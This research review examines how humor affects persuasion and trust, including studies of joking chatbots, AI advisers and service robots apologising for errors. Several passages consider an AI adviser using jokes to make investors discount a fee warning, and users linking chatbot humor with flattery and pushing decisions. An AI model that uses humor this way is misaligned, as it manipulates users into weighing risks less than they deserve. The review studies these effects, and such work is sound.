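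The two processes also call for different remedies. If the joke distracted the investor, more time can help, because the investor can reread a written reply and notice an objection they missed, which someone watching television can't do. If the investor discounted what the adviser said, more time won't help, but a plain statement that the adviser means it might.

### Do jokes make a fact seem less true or a problem less serious?

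Bitterly and Schweitzer showed that joking while admitting something unflattering makes the speaker look better and the admission seem less true. A joke may also make listeners rely less on everything else the speaker says around that point. Bitterly and Schweitzer's explanation is that listeners normally assume a speaker wants to convey information, but when the speaker jokes, they may infer that the speaker now wants to entertain them.

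One of Bitterly and Schweitzer's examples is a job candidate who says, "I am not good at math. Geometry is where I draw the line." The candidate admits the weakness plainly before making the joke. The salary joke has the same structure, so on their account the investor could learn the fee from the set-up and still find it less believable because of the punchline.

In the first of five studies, 188 people sat in a classroom and wrote testimonials for a university writing center. Two actors working for the researchers presented theirs first. In some sessions the second actor said, "I do not write well," and in others the same actor said, "I don't write good," and added that the center could help others write "gooder" too. On seven-point scales, people rated the joking actor as warmer (6.04 against 5.29), more competent, and higher in status.

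In the study, the joke improved the actor's image, but this is not a good test of disbelief. Someone who makes grammatical mistakes for comic effect knows the correct grammar, so the joke itself gave the audience good reason to conclude that the actor could write, despite the admission. The geometry pun is a fairer test in this respect, though a listener might take its quick wit as a sign of ability.

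Neither kind of inference gives the investor a good reason to doubt the fee. The adviser's joke about its pay doesn't suggest that the fund charges less than 1.5%, and the investor can look the number up. A vaguer warning would be easier to doubt. If the adviser said, "I'm not great at predicting markets, but then I've never been outdoors," the investor might well decide that it was being modest.

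Bitterly and Schweitzer also found that joking improved a speaker's image when the admitted weakness was highly relevant to the listener. These listeners have the most to lose from taking the admission too lightly, so the finding is a reason to worry about advisers who joke about their limitations. But the experiments were about people managing the impression they made on an interviewer or an audience, whereas a user can decide whether an AI can predict markets without judging how warm it is.

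People can also fully believe a warning and still not be bothered by it. *Using Humor to "Sell" Good Life Choices* (Schiro, 2016) tested this with social advertisements, which promote things like safe driving instead of products. Several of the ads warned against texting while driving, including a set of mock tombstones with either funny or serious inscriptions. Across four studies, humor made people see the problem as less serious.

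This happened even when people did not find the ad funny, so amusement can't have been the whole cause. Perhaps people take the attempt to joke as a sign that the speaker isn't very concerned, so an organization that puts puns on a tombstone seems less worried about the deaths.

However, people liked an ad more when they found it funnier, and those who liked it more tended to be more persuaded. A very funny ad could therefore make up for being less serious. Schiro concludes that humor may be worthwhile in such campaigns because funny ads can reach more people, not because they persuade better than serious ones.

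Humor in a road safety ad weakens the warning by trivializing the danger, but supports it by making people like the ad. In a sales conversation, a joke about a fund's fee would trivialize the fee and make the seller more likable, and both effects would favor the purchase. Averages from public health campaigns may therefore understate the harm of humor when the persuader would prefer people to ignore a warning. No experiment has tested this directly.

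### Does a joke make people mind less about being told what to do?

People often resist advice simply because it sounds like an order. Psychologists call this reactance, a mixture of anger and negative thoughts that arises when people feel someone is limiting their freedom. It can make them do the opposite of what the message recommends. A joke might prevent this by making an order sound friendlier, and many campaigners hope it will.

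*Two Sides of the Same Quip*, a 2025 study by researchers at Furman University, tested humor in vaccine messages during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers showed 190 people who were not yet fully vaccinated a social media post that appeared to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some versions politely asked readers to choose a vaccine, and others told them they "MUST" get one. Each post also included either a plain statement that the vaccines work or a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine.

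Forceful wording made people feel that the post threatened their freedom, raising the average from 3.09 to 3.97 on a seven-point scale. The joke did not reduce this effect. It had two opposing effects on reactance. People who found the post funnier reported less reactance, which by itself would have lowered reactance by roughly 0.17 standard deviations among those who saw the joke. But apart from how funny people found the post, seeing the joke raised reactance by roughly 0.33 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that the joke did more harm than good.

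There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. People who were already comfortable with vaccination may have been both more amused and less annoyed. The plain statement also gave evidence that the vaccine works, while the joke made light of a worry that some readers had. Those readers may have resented the dismissal rather than the humor.

Still, other research points the same way. *Being funny is not enough* reports that ads meant to be funny can cause negative emotions however funny people find them. In the study of the German comedy show, people who found the organ donation routine funnier also reported less reactance (r = -.19) and slightly less counterarguing (r = -.08). But everyone in those correlations had heard the jokes, so they can't show whether a serious talk would have annoyed people more.

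In a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Can Humor Decrease Reactance to Behavioral Interventions?*, Pechmann (2025) matched the funny and serious versions more closely. The 104 participants saw a poster of a man adjusting his bicycle helmet, with either the slogan "Protect your head!" or "Strap it like it's hot!", a play on a Snoop Dogg song. Both versions had the same picture and the same warning that about 70% of cyclists in fatal accidents had not been wearing a helmet.

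Pechmann found no reduction in reactance. The estimate was close to zero, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect, with a margin of error of about one scale point in either direction. People who saw the joke felt about half a point less threat to their freedom on a seven-point scale, but a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = .06).

The poster may have provoked too little reactance for a joke to reduce. Average reactance was only 2.36 out of 7, and few people resent advice to wear a helmet. People also rated the funny slogan only about 4 out of 7 for funniness, compared with 3 for the serious one.

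The placement of the joke could explain why the sense of threat fell slightly in Vienna but not at Furman. The Vienna helmet slogan made the order itself a joke, while the Furman vaccine post put a joke beside an order in capital letters, which stayed as blunt as before. An adviser that says "You MUST buy this fund" and then makes a quip is more like the vaccine post. This comparison rests on one result that narrowly missed statistical significance, so it is more a hypothesis to test than a finding.

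### What "lowered scrutiny" can mean

The claim that humor lowers scrutiny can mean that listeners raise fewer objections, get worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, or give a warning less weight than it deserves. An experiment that measures one of these effects provides little evidence about the others.

Researchers have most often measured objections, usually by asking people to list their thoughts or to say whether they questioned what they heard. People raised fewer objections to both Young's jokes and Nabi and colleagues' messages. But having fewer objections doesn't necessarily mean someone has judged badly. An investor may have few objections to a fund because it is excellent, while another may think of several weak objections to a bad fund and still buy it.

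The ability to tell good arguments from bad ones is closer to what most people mean by good judgment, and a study needs both kinds of argument to measure it. Suppose that without jokes, 70% of investors accept a good fund and 30% accept a poor one, a gap of 40 percentage points. If a joking adviser persuades 80% to buy the good fund and 40% to buy the poor one, the gap is still 40 points. The joke has made people more willing to buy either fund, which costs some of them money, but they tell the funds apart as well as before. If the figures with the joke are instead 72% and 55%, the gap shrinks to 17 points, and people are telling the funds apart less well.

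The website Business Psychology - Latest Findings describes an experiment by Thomas Cline of West Virginia Wesleyan College. Cline varied the humor in print ads and the strength of their claims about a product that nobody needs. Humor helped more when the claims were weak, so it narrowed the advantage of strong claims. Distraction would produce this result, but so would people relying on how much they liked the ad when they found no good reason to buy. People also have little reason to study claims about something they don't need, so they may be much harder to distract when choosing a pension.

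The evidence on warnings is mixed because researchers have measured different parts of the process. Bitterly and Schweitzer measured whether people believed an admission, Schiro measured whether they took a problem seriously, and Betsch and colleagues measured fear. In a second study, Betsch's team gave 144 people the same information about organ donation in a funny or a serious podcast. Both versions improved attitudes and intentions equally, but the funny one was especially good at reducing fears.

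Some of those fears were mistaken, such as the fear of not really being dead after brain death, and a joke that helps someone let go of a mistaken fear improves their judgment. The same joke could do harm if the fear were justified. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to know how much weight a warning deserves, which is easier to work out for a fee than for most things. An annual charge of 1.5% has a known cost, so an experiment could compare what investors would pay to avoid it after reading a plain reply or a joking one. None of the research on human humor described here includes that experiment.

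## Do people like and trust an AI more when it jokes?

A few experiments suggest that people like a computer more when it jokes with them. The evidence on trust is weaker and partly negative. In a German study, people found an AI less trustworthy for a few seconds after it joked. Mocking humor leaves users less satisfied than no humor.

Besides liking and trust, researchers often measure social presence (the sense of dealing with someone rather than operating a device) and satisfaction (a judgment of how well the AI did its job).

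### The same jokes from a person and a computer

In the late 1990s John Morkes, Hadyn Kernal and Clifford Nass tested whether a computer's jokes work as well as a person's. Nass's "computers are social actors" thesis predicts that they should. *Effects of Humor in Task-Oriented Human-Computer Interaction and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Morkes, 2000) describes four experiments. The team published the first two in 1999.

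In the first experiment, participants worked on a task over a computer network, supposedly with a partner in another room. A program supplied all the partner's comments, in two versions that differed only in whether they contained humor. People who received the jokes rated their partner as more likable, felt more similar to them, reported more cooperation and made more jokes themselves. Humor made no difference to how long participants took or how much effort they put in, which counts against the worry that a joking computer wastes people's time.

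The second experiment used the same method, except that participants believed they were working with a computer. The results were broadly the same, so the jokes appear to have made the computer more likable too. But these participants laughed less, were less sociable, felt less similar to their partner and spent less time on the task than those who thought they were working with a person. Morkes concluded that people do not respond identically to computers and humans.

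The other two experiments added a group that received jokes people considered unfunny. When the jokes supposedly came from a person, this group answered mostly like people who had received no jokes, but replied less sociably. The results for the computer were similar. Across both experiments, people who thought their partner was human showed more amusement than people who thought it was a computer, but they liked the partner less, perhaps because they expected more of a person.

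These experiments show how to isolate the effect of a joke well, but they are old, and Heyselaar did not replicate Nass's politeness experiment, which is a reason to be careful with results from that period. They also measured liking and sociability among participants who were not relying on the computer for advice about money or health.

### A film adviser with five personalities

Dregger and colleagues ran a more recent humor experiment with a real language model. German-speaking participants asked a chatbot to recommend films based on the genres, periods, actors and directors they liked. The chatbot ran on the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the chatbot. Three had instructions to use affiliative, self-deprecating or aggressive humor, one had instructions to be serious, and one had no instructions about personality.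 The analysis includes the 172 of 217 participants who exchanged enough messages and spent at least 12 minutes on the study.

Participants then filled in the Artificial Personality Questionnaire, which the researchers developed because questions about human personality often make little sense for machines. It contained 90 statements about behavior, such as "The system makes jokes about the user." The researchers later cut it to 69 items and made a shorter version with 41. In a later experiment, they tried a standard questionnaire for the "Big Five" human personality traits on a chatbot, but the answers for four of the five traits were too inconsistent to use.

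The averages below show how strongly users of each version noticed each style of humor.

| Version of the chatbot | Aggressive humor | Affiliative humor | Self-deprecating humor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 4.00 | 2.87 | 2.64 |
| Affiliative | 2.29 | 3.04 | 2.85 |
| Self-deprecating | 2.25 | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Serious | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| No instructions | 1.88 | 2.09 | 2.35 |

Users recognized all three styles. Aggressive humor was the easiest to tell apart, while the two kinder styles overlapped. Users rated the self-deprecating chatbot about as high on affiliative humor as on self-deprecating humor, and higher on affiliative humor than the affiliative chatbot itself. Self-deprecating jokes also ease the conversation, so the overlap is not surprising. It suggests that the investor would take the adviser's joke about its pay as friendly.

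Aggressive humor clearly lowered satisfaction, which averaged 2.77 with the aggressive chatbot, compared with 3.68 with the one that had no instructions and 3.69 with the serious one. The gap between the aggressive chatbot and the one without instructions was very large (d of about 1.1). The aggressive chatbot also produced less social presence than the affiliative one (2.50 against 3.17). Differences in enjoyment were small enough to be due to chance.

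Affiliative humor did not make people more satisfied. Its average satisfaction score of 3.51 was slightly below those of the two versions that hardly joked. But each of the five groups had only 31 to 39 people, and a comparison of groups that small will usually fail to detect a difference of less than about 0.7 standard deviations. Given how much the answers varied, affiliative humor could have raised satisfaction by as much as 0.3 points over the version without instructions, or lowered it by as much as 0.6. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that mockery lowers satisfaction than that friendly jokes have no effect.

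Two features of the chatbot may have made its friendly jokes less effective. GPT-4o is several generations behind current models, which may joke better. It also joked in almost every reply, which few people would enjoy from a human adviser. Dregger and colleagues say that models tend to overdo a personality when told to show one.

A moderate amount of personality may work better than a lot. *Vibe Check* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI assistant expressed its personality weakly, moderately or strongly while helping people with tasks. People trusted and liked the moderate version more than the weak one, with median trust scores of 5.90 and 5.35. They also liked the moderate version more than the strong one and thought it more intelligent. Personality in this experiment covered much more than humor, so the result only indirectly supports joking in moderation.

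Developers can't prevent aggressive humor just by leaving it out of the instructions. According to *Not Human, Funnier*, AI models generally avoid open jokes about race and gender but sometimes use seemingly harmless stereotypes about age, weight or disability. A user who is the target of such a joke may well feel mocked.

### Does a joking AI seem more manipulative?

The film experiment did not measure whether people trusted the chatbot. The "trust" items in its questionnaire are about whether the system trusts the user.

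Another experiment by Dregger and colleagues hints at how humor and distrust might be related. In it, 135 people used a chatbot to work out whether an email was a phishing attack. The researchers varied how robotic the chatbot sounded, not how much it joked. People who saw more humor in the chatbot also tended to see more Machiavellianism (r = .30), the researchers' term for traits such as lying, flattery and pushing the user toward a decision.

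One possible reason is that people take jokes from a machine as an attempt to win them over. Another is that some people are more inclined to attribute human qualities to machines, both good and bad. The second explanation has some support. Such people gave the chatbot higher scores for humor in the film experiment, and gave higher scores for Machiavellianism in the phishing experiment. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that varied the humor.

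### Trust, second by second

In *Empathic, humorous, and…trustworthy?*, Jonas and Taddicken measured how trustworthy an AI seemed at each moment of a conversation. Participants watched a nearly ten-minute video in which a person asked a voice-based AI about nutritional supplements. The researchers wrote the dialogue and added a few humorous and a few empathic remarks to the AI's otherwise factual answers. While watching, participants moved a slider between 0 (not trustworthy at all) and 100 (very trustworthy).

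In the laboratory, 36 people gave an average rating of 66. After every humorous remark, the average fell to between 33 and 39, then recovered quickly. Ratings were highest after the AI named its sources, drew distinctions or explained the risks of supplements. Most empathic remarks made no noticeable difference.

The researchers then showed the same video online to 503 people who matched the German population in gender, age and education. The average was again about 67 and the drops were less dramatic, and one drop after a self-deprecating joke disappeared. The overall average also hid large differences between people, whom the researchers sorted into four groups:

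- About 44% gave moderately high ratings, which fell to around 61 after three of the humorous passages. They thought the AI quite humanlike.
- About 30% were more skeptical of AI. Their ratings fell to between 44 and 47 after all the humorous passages.
- About 19% trusted the AI highly throughout, and the jokes made no visible difference. They had the most positive attitudes to AI and found this one the funniest.
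- About 7% distrusted it from beginning to end. Even their low ratings dropped to around 16 after two of the jokes.

Many of the 15 laboratory participants interviewed said the humor seemed fake or unprofessional. They expected an AI that explained science to be as factual as a doctor. One participant thought the jokes were meant to increase trust, and so trusted the AI less. If many investors reasoned this way, an adviser's joke would protect them by reminding them that the conversation is meant to influence them.

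However, the study can't show that an AI should avoid jokes. No participant saw a version without them, so we don't know whether the jokes lowered the final ratings. A drop that lasts a few seconds may not affect whether someone follows the advice. Participants may also have moved the slider down because they disliked a joke, even if they still believed the information. And the jokes were added to the explanation, whereas people might have preferred jokes that helped to explain something, as one interviewee pointed out.

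Other research that Jonas and Taddicken cite is mixed. In a 2013 study of hotel services, humor could make an AI agent seem friendlier without making it more trustworthy. Two later studies found that well-timed humor can increase trust in a chatbot and make it seem more competent. Timing may matter most after the chatbot has made a mistake, when a joke could help repair the damage.

### A funnier robot without more rapport

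People can also find a machine much funnier without expecting to get on better with it. In *Would you be impressed*, Siskind, Nichols and Gomez (2024) used stage magicians' techniques in conversations with Haru, a small tabletop robot. In the "magical" conversation, Haru teased the person, pretended to misunderstand their name, returned to earlier topics and ended with a surprise. The control conversation covered the same topics plainly.

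Thirty-four people watched videos of both conversations and found the magical Haru much funnier (d = 1.16). They also answered 17 questions about the rapport they would expect to have with the robot, such as whether it would be a good conversation partner. None of the 17 answers differed significantly between the two versions, and the largest difference was small (d = 0.21). Both versions got the same average score for friendliness.

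Viewers thought that the person in the magical video was happier and more interested, and that Haru had formed a stronger emotional connection with that person, but they did not expect more rapport with the robot themselves. The person in the video was one of the researchers, who knew what the robot was meant to do and may have reacted more warmly to it.

The experiment doesn't isolate humor, because the magical conversation was also longer and more personal. Everyone watched the control video first, so viewers may have warmed to the second video partly because they were used to the robot. Those differences should have favored the magical version, so the lack of a gain in expected rapport is more surprising. But the robot paid no attention to the people watching, so they had little reason to feel rapport with it.

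When people talk to a robot themselves, friendly conversation can increase rapport. In *See You Later, Alligator* (2025), people who worked with a robot that made small talk reported more rapport than people whose robot stuck to the task. All 29 people in the small-talk group chatted with the robot, and 59% asked it questions of their own. As in the bargaining experiments, friendliness may be enough without jokes.

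### How funny are AI jokes?

For several years, language models have been able to write jokes that people find reasonably funny. *A funny companion* (Rao, Wu and Cai, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Gorenz and Schwarz in which people who did not know the source rated jokes from ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, as at least as funny as human ones.

Researchers often use other AI models to judge the humor of newer ones. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) ran a tournament that compared nine models' jokes in pairs. The rankings from its two AI judges disagreed on the order of only two of the 36 pairs of models. Larger models did not always win, and smaller ones trained specifically in humor did as well as some far larger models. The winners tended to be better at things like incongruity, brevity and escalation.

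But AI judges can agree with each other and still disagree with people about what is funny. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) compared human and AI ratings of answers in Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give funny replies to a prompt, and found only weak agreement. The models gave high marks to answers unrelated to the prompt, though people consistently found those answers unfunny. A chatbot with the same weakness could make an irrelevant joke and not detect that the user didn't find it funny.

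People often disagree about which jokes are funny. For *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7% of them. An AI judge matched the human consensus on 58.3%. So a company can't tell from a high humor ranking whether a particular customer will laugh. For the same reason, an experiment using one joke could easily make humor look better or worse than it is.

### Does an AI label make a joke less funny?

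Being told that a joke came from an AI seems to have little effect on how people respond to it. Bower and Steyvers found almost no difference when they changed the label on human-written jokes. Rao and colleagues showed puns in Mandarin to 57 people, who believed that either an AI companion or another person was sending them. Participants tried to guess each punchline, saw the answer and rated how funny it was on a five-point scale. On average, they rated the puns 1.94 points funnier than ordinary sentences when they thought an AI had sent them and 1.63 points funnier when they thought a person had, a difference that was not statistically significant.

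Labels saying whether a human or an AI wrote a text matter more for other kinds of writing. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) showed people rephrased text, news summaries and persuasive writing. People could not tell the human and AI texts apart, but they preferred those labeled as human by more than 30%, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. In *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), readers found AI-written synopses less attractive once they knew an AI had written them.

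The reason may be that people can judge a joke right away by whether it amuses them, while they have to rely more on the source when they read a persuasive text or a news summary. If so, an "AI" label may make people more careful about an adviser's claims without spoiling its jokes much. Nobody has tested both in the same conversation. The puns had also passed a test for funniness before the experiment, and the label might hurt weaker jokes more, as it did in the advertising study by Mroz-Gorgon and Skowron.

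Rao and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity. When the puns supposedly came from an AI, an early response linked to working out a surprising meaning was weaker, and a later response linked to emotion and evaluation was stronger. The researchers suggest that people expected little from the AI and were pleasantly surprised. The later response was slightly stronger in people who already considered AI chatbots trustworthy. But they had given their opinions before they saw any puns, so the result can't show that jokes build trust. Trust may make people more receptive to jokes.

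### What happens after days or months?

Rapport usually takes time to develop, and a joke that works once can become tiresome when repeated. Most of the experiments above lasted under an hour, so they provide little evidence about either.

Sun, Teljeur and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day trial of a chatbot that encouraged people to exercise, reported in *Can a Funny Chatbot Make a Difference?* They randomly assigned 66 participants to a humorous chatbot, a serious one or none. The two chatbots' conversations had the same length and basic content, with techniques such as setting goals and planning when to exercise. The humorous chatbot used affiliative humor, which ChatGPT helped adapt to what each person had written. Participants talked to the chatbot every other day and reported their engagement, motivation and physical activity daily.

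The humorous style increased physical activity over time. The researchers' analysis suggests that this was because people were more engaged with the chatbot, not because they were more motivated to exercise. This is one of the few trials to test an AI's humor over more than one conversation, and its two chatbots were nearly the same apart from the humor. But each group had only about 22 people, who reported their own activity, and exercising more may have made them more engaged rather than the other way around. Engagement is also different from liking or trust, since people can keep using a chatbot that they wouldn't rely on for important advice.

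In a much longer program, lasting 12 months, an animated health coach told daily jokes while encouraging people to exercise and protect themselves from the sun. Sillice, Morokoff and colleagues (2018), in *Using Relational Agents to Promote Exercise and Sun Protection*, interviewed 34 users about a year after the program ended. Eleven remembered the jokes as funny, eight remembered some as funny, and 13 could not remember whether they were funny.

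The coach made a better impression than its jokes. Most of the 34 said it seemed to care about their exercise and sun protection, and none had doubted its feedback. Twenty-six said their positive feelings toward it had stayed the same, and six said those feelings had grown. But 12 found the conversations limited, with answers that were too general or became repetitive.

These interviews probably give too favorable a picture. Fewer than half of the people assigned to the coach completed the program. The researchers invited only those who did, and only 16% of those invited took part. People who had tired of the jokes were more likely to have left. The coach also offered praise, stories, small talk and sympathy, so it is unclear how much the humor contributed to people's trust.

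Goodwill toward a chatbot can also fade quickly. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study in which 118 people had seven five-minute conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. As time went on, they found it less socially attractive and told it less about themselves, and at the end they did not regard it as a friend. The study wasn't about humor, but it shows why a good first impression is weak evidence of lasting rapport.

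None of these studies measured how quickly people tire of an AI's jokes. In the experiment by Rao and colleagues, the later brain response to the AI's puns grew stronger as the session went on, and Joshi found that people appreciated AI jokes more after seeing more of them. In both cases, people read a series of different jokes. The results don't show how an investor would react to an adviser that repeats its joke about having no salary whenever the investor asks about a fee, or to one that makes a new joke in every reply. To measure the effects of repetition and of frequent joking, researchers would have to vary the two separately and follow the same users for weeks.

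## Do people forgive an AI's mistakes more readily when it jokes about them?

They often do if the mistake is small. In several experiments, people were more forgiving of a chatbot or robot that made fun of its own error than of one that apologized plainly. The advantage shrinks or disappears when the error is serious, and in some experiments a polite apology worked better. This is one of the most directly tested questions about AI humor, but the researchers measured how customers felt about the mistake and the apology, not whether they were more careful with the AI afterwards.

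### A wrong color and a refused refund

Xie, Zhou, Liang, Zhao and Lu (2025) of Hefei University of Technology ran the largest set of experiments, testing customer-service chatbots on 1,919 people in four online studies. *Humor makes it easier to forgive AI mistakes*, a Science Says newsletter article for marketers, summarizes the results. After a wrong recommendation, people were up to 47.8% more forgiving if the chatbot made a self-deprecating joke than if it used no humor, and up to 33.9% more forgiving if it made a friendly joke. In after-sales service, the gains were 25.6% for self-deprecating jokes and 15.7% for friendly ones.

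The self-deprecating and friendly jokes were not very different. For example, the self-deprecating "I'm a bit more 'artificial' than 'intelligent' today" and the friendly "AI needs coffee too, let me try again" both make light of the AI's limits.

The size of these effects is unclear because the newsletter gives percentages without the scores behind them. On a seven-point scale, a 48% rise could take people from 2.5 to 3.7, which is still fairly unforgiving, or from 4.0 to 5.9, which would leave them with hardly any grudge. The 47.8% figure is also reported as "up to", so it is the best result, not the typical one.

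Jokes helped when the chatbot had recommended a sweater in the wrong color, but they made no difference when it had refused a refund the customer was entitled to. The proposed explanation is that humor relieves tension, which helps people get over their anger. A customer who is still waiting for money has a reason to stay angry. The company also gains by refusing a refund but not by recommending the wrong color, so some customers may have minded its motive more than the size of the loss.

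### Which reply contains the better apology?

The self-mocking reply also did better than the plain one in *The Impact of AI's Response Method on Service Recovery Satisfaction*, a 2023 paper with three experiments. In the first, 117 people read a chat in which a shop's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about virtual-reality glasses. In the plain reply, the chatbot apologized for not solving the problem and said it hoped to help next time. In the self-mocking reply, it said it had just been bragging about how many problems it could solve, called itself "not intelligent at all" and said it was very sorry. The second experiment, with 196 people, used nearly the same replies in a chocolate shop.

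In the third experiment, 209 people watched a video of a robot in a shopping mall. Some saw the robot understand a store's name only after the customer had repeated it five or six times, and others saw it send the customer to the wrong place.

*Comparing the Effects of Courteous vs. Humorous Apologies for Chatbot Service Recovery* (Seo, 2024) found the opposite. The 138 participants, all adults in South Korea, imagined that a T-shirt they had ordered a week earlier had not arrived. They then typed a question to a working chatbot that Seo had built. The chatbot could not help and apologized either courteously or humorously. People found the courteous apology more sincere (3.03 against 2.13 on a seven-point scale) and were more inclined to keep using the chatbot after it (3.02 against 2.39).

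The averages below show how satisfied people were with the way the AI responded to its failure.

| Failure | Plain or courteous reply | Joking reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer about VR glasses | 3.12 | 3.85 | +0.73 |
| Wrong answer about chocolate | 2.42 | 3.34 | +0.92 |
| Mall robot slow to understand | 4.12 | 4.91 | +0.79 |
| Mall robot gave wrong location | 4.04 | 4.18 | +0.14 |
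| No answer about a late T-shirt (Seo) | 2.38 | 1.97 | −0.41 |

All five rows use seven-point scales, but Seo asked different questions, so only the direction of that result can be compared with the others. In all three chatbot experiments, the average rating was below the midpoint of 4 even for the better reply, so the joke made people less dissatisfied but still not satisfied on average.

In all of these comparisons, the joking and serious replies differed in more than humor. Xiao Mei's joking reply admitted the mistake more fully than the plain one and apologized more strongly. Seo made the serious reply more apologetic. After a pilot test with 12 people found no significant difference between the two messages, Seo added repeated apologies to the courteous one and lightened the humorous one with emoticons and the Korean equivalent of "haha". In both sets of experiments, people preferred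 the reply that apologized more thoroughly, whether or not it contained a joke, and that alone could explain the contradictory results. Seo's humor was also weak, as people rated the humorous apology only 3.87 out of 7 for humor.

The idea that the apology matters more than the joke fits findings about sincerity. In Seo's analysis, the courteous message had no further advantage in satisfaction after controlling for how sincere it seemed. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Language Styles, Recovery Strategies and Users' Willingness to Forgive*, found that a humorous style made a generative AI seem more sincere after a failure, and that people who thought it more sincere were more willing to forgive it. Humor also increased social presence, but it had no significant effect on forgiveness except through sincerity and social presence. When the reported path coefficients are multiplied out, more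 than four-fifths of humor's indirect effect involved sincerity.

A joke may help when people hear it as an admission of fault and hurt when they hear it as a way to avoid admitting fault. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the analyses, because people rated sincerity and forgiveness in the same questionnaire. Someone who had already decided to forgive the AI might have rated it as more sincere for that reason.

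In the mall experiment, the joke helped when the robot was slow to understand, but hardly at all when it gave the wrong location. The paper explains this by distinguishing failures in how a service treats the customer from failures to deliver what the customer came for. A laugh can make up for the first kind, but after the second, the customer wants a solution. By that definition, though, Xiao Mei's wrong answers were also failures to deliver, and the joke worked there. How much the mistake inconveniences the customer may explain the results better. A wrong answer about chocolate is a very small inconvenience, while the customer in the mall had walked to the wrong place. This would fit the limit Xie and colleagues found.

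### The speaker and the customer

People also expect different kinds of apology from different robots. In *Polite or playful?*, Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments in which people imagined a service robot's failure, and measured how likely they were to speak badly of the service to others. Humorous apologies worked better for robots that seemed warm, and polite ones for robots that seemed competent. When the style didn't suit the robot, the apology violated people's expectations, and they were more likely to speak badly of the service. After a severe failure, however, polite apologies worked better for both types.

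The customer's purpose matters in much the same way. OwnYourAI's *The influence of AI service robots' humorous response strategies on consumer forgiveness*, an AI vendor's summary of three studies with 780 people, reports that people seeking enjoyment forgave a robot more readily when it joked at its own expense, because it seemed warmer. People who wanted a task done efficiently were more forgiving after a plain reply, because it made the robot seem more competent. If this applies to financial advice, an investor who has just been given the wrong fee by an AI adviser would probably prefer a plain correction.

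Companies can sometimes do better with self-enhancing jokes than with self-deprecating ones. *Self-enhancing or self-deprecating* (2025) compared the two styles in three scenario experiments about hotel robots with faults such as slow responses. A slow self-enhancing robot might say, "I'm giving you time to admire the lobby." People were more willing to keep using the self-enhancing robot than the self-deprecating one, especially in luxury hotels and for standardized services. They also saw it as more playful and more expert.

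This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the one from Hefei. Xie and colleagues did not test self-enhancing humor, and forgiving a robot is different from wanting to use it again. A guest might forgive a robot that admits to being slow but still go to the front desk next time. A robot that makes light of its slowness admits less, so the guest may keep more confidence in it.

Joking about their own failures works less well for companies than for chatbots. *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication* (2025) reports two studies in which a firm's self-deprecating humor made customers uncomfortable and less willing to forgive the firm or come back. Customers were more uncomfortable when the joke seemed less harmless. An earlier conference version, *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor* (2022), used imagined failures by online retailers and restaurants,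 and attributed the effect to the joking firm seeming dishonest.

*Don't Humor Me!* (2025) studied companies that joke when replying to complaints on social media. The humor made the companies seem less moral, which left customers feeling worse and less forgiving. Customers minded the humor less if the failure had little to do with the company's main business, or if the company had already fixed it. Timing might be another reason for Seo's result, because the chatbot joked while the T-shirt was still missing.

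Kobel and Groeppel-Klein (2021) are more positive about humor after a failure. In *No laughing matter, or a secret weapon?*, they found that humor can relieve customers' anger, but only if customers think it is funny. According to Seo, they also found humor less effective than a sincere apology.

People might accept jokes from a chatbot that would annoy them from a company. Shin, Bunosso and Levine, in *The influence of chatbot humour on consumer evaluations of services*, found in three experiments that humor made customers more satisfied when a chatbot used it but not when a human agent did. The joke may be a pleasant surprise because customers expect little from a chatbot, as Rao and colleagues suggested about their puns. *The Impact of AI's Response Method on Service Recovery Satisfaction* suggests that jokes may also work because an AI mocking its own performance appears to side with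 the customer against the shop or the algorithm. A company can't easily side against itself, but the chatbot still works for the company, which is responsible for what it says.

That explanation is untested because none of these experiments had a chatbot and a company make the same joke about the same failure. The jokes may also have differed in quality.

### Joking about an advertisement's AI author

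Some people think less of an advertisement because an AI made it, even if they find nothing else wrong with it. In *Alleviating Aversion to Artificial Intelligence in Digital Advertising with Humorous Disclosures*, Karpinska-Krakowiak, Hajduk and colleagues, including Mroz-Gorgon and Skowron, tested whether a joke could reduce this reaction while still telling people that an AI made the ad. In the first of their three studies, people rated an AI lower only for the weaker of two jokes.

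In the second study, 215 people saw an ad for an invented brand of backpack, beside a line that disclosed that AI had created the whole ad. For half of them, the line added a joke that the company would take credit if the ad was a masterpiece and blame the Wi-Fi if it wasn't. Those who read the joke were somewhat more interested in buying the backpack, averaging 3.40 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.91 for the others (d ≈ 0.3).

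The third study used ads for a burger restaurant and kept the answers of 586 people. It varied how funny the disclosure was and whether the disclosure named an AI or a human as the ad's creator. The table shows average intentions to buy.

| Disclosure | AI author | Human author | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnier joke | 3.85 | 4.70 | 0.85 |
| Weaker joke | 3.25 | 3.87 | 0.62 |
| No joke | 2.92 | 4.42 | 1.50 |

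The funnier joke raised interest in the AI's ad by almost a full point, but interest stayed below that for a human-made ad with no joke. The weaker joke made no significant difference to the AI's ad. The gap between the AI's ad and the human-made ad was smallest with the weaker joke, mostly because the human-made ad scored lower with that joke than with none. A company that compared only the gaps would therefore choose the weaker joke.

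Despite the jokes, people understood who was said to have made the ad. On a scale from 1 (entirely human) to 7 (entirely AI), people who had read that an AI made it answered 6.42 on average, and those who had read that a human did answered 2.32. These averages combine the funny and serious versions, so the ad's source could have been slightly less clear in one version than in the other.

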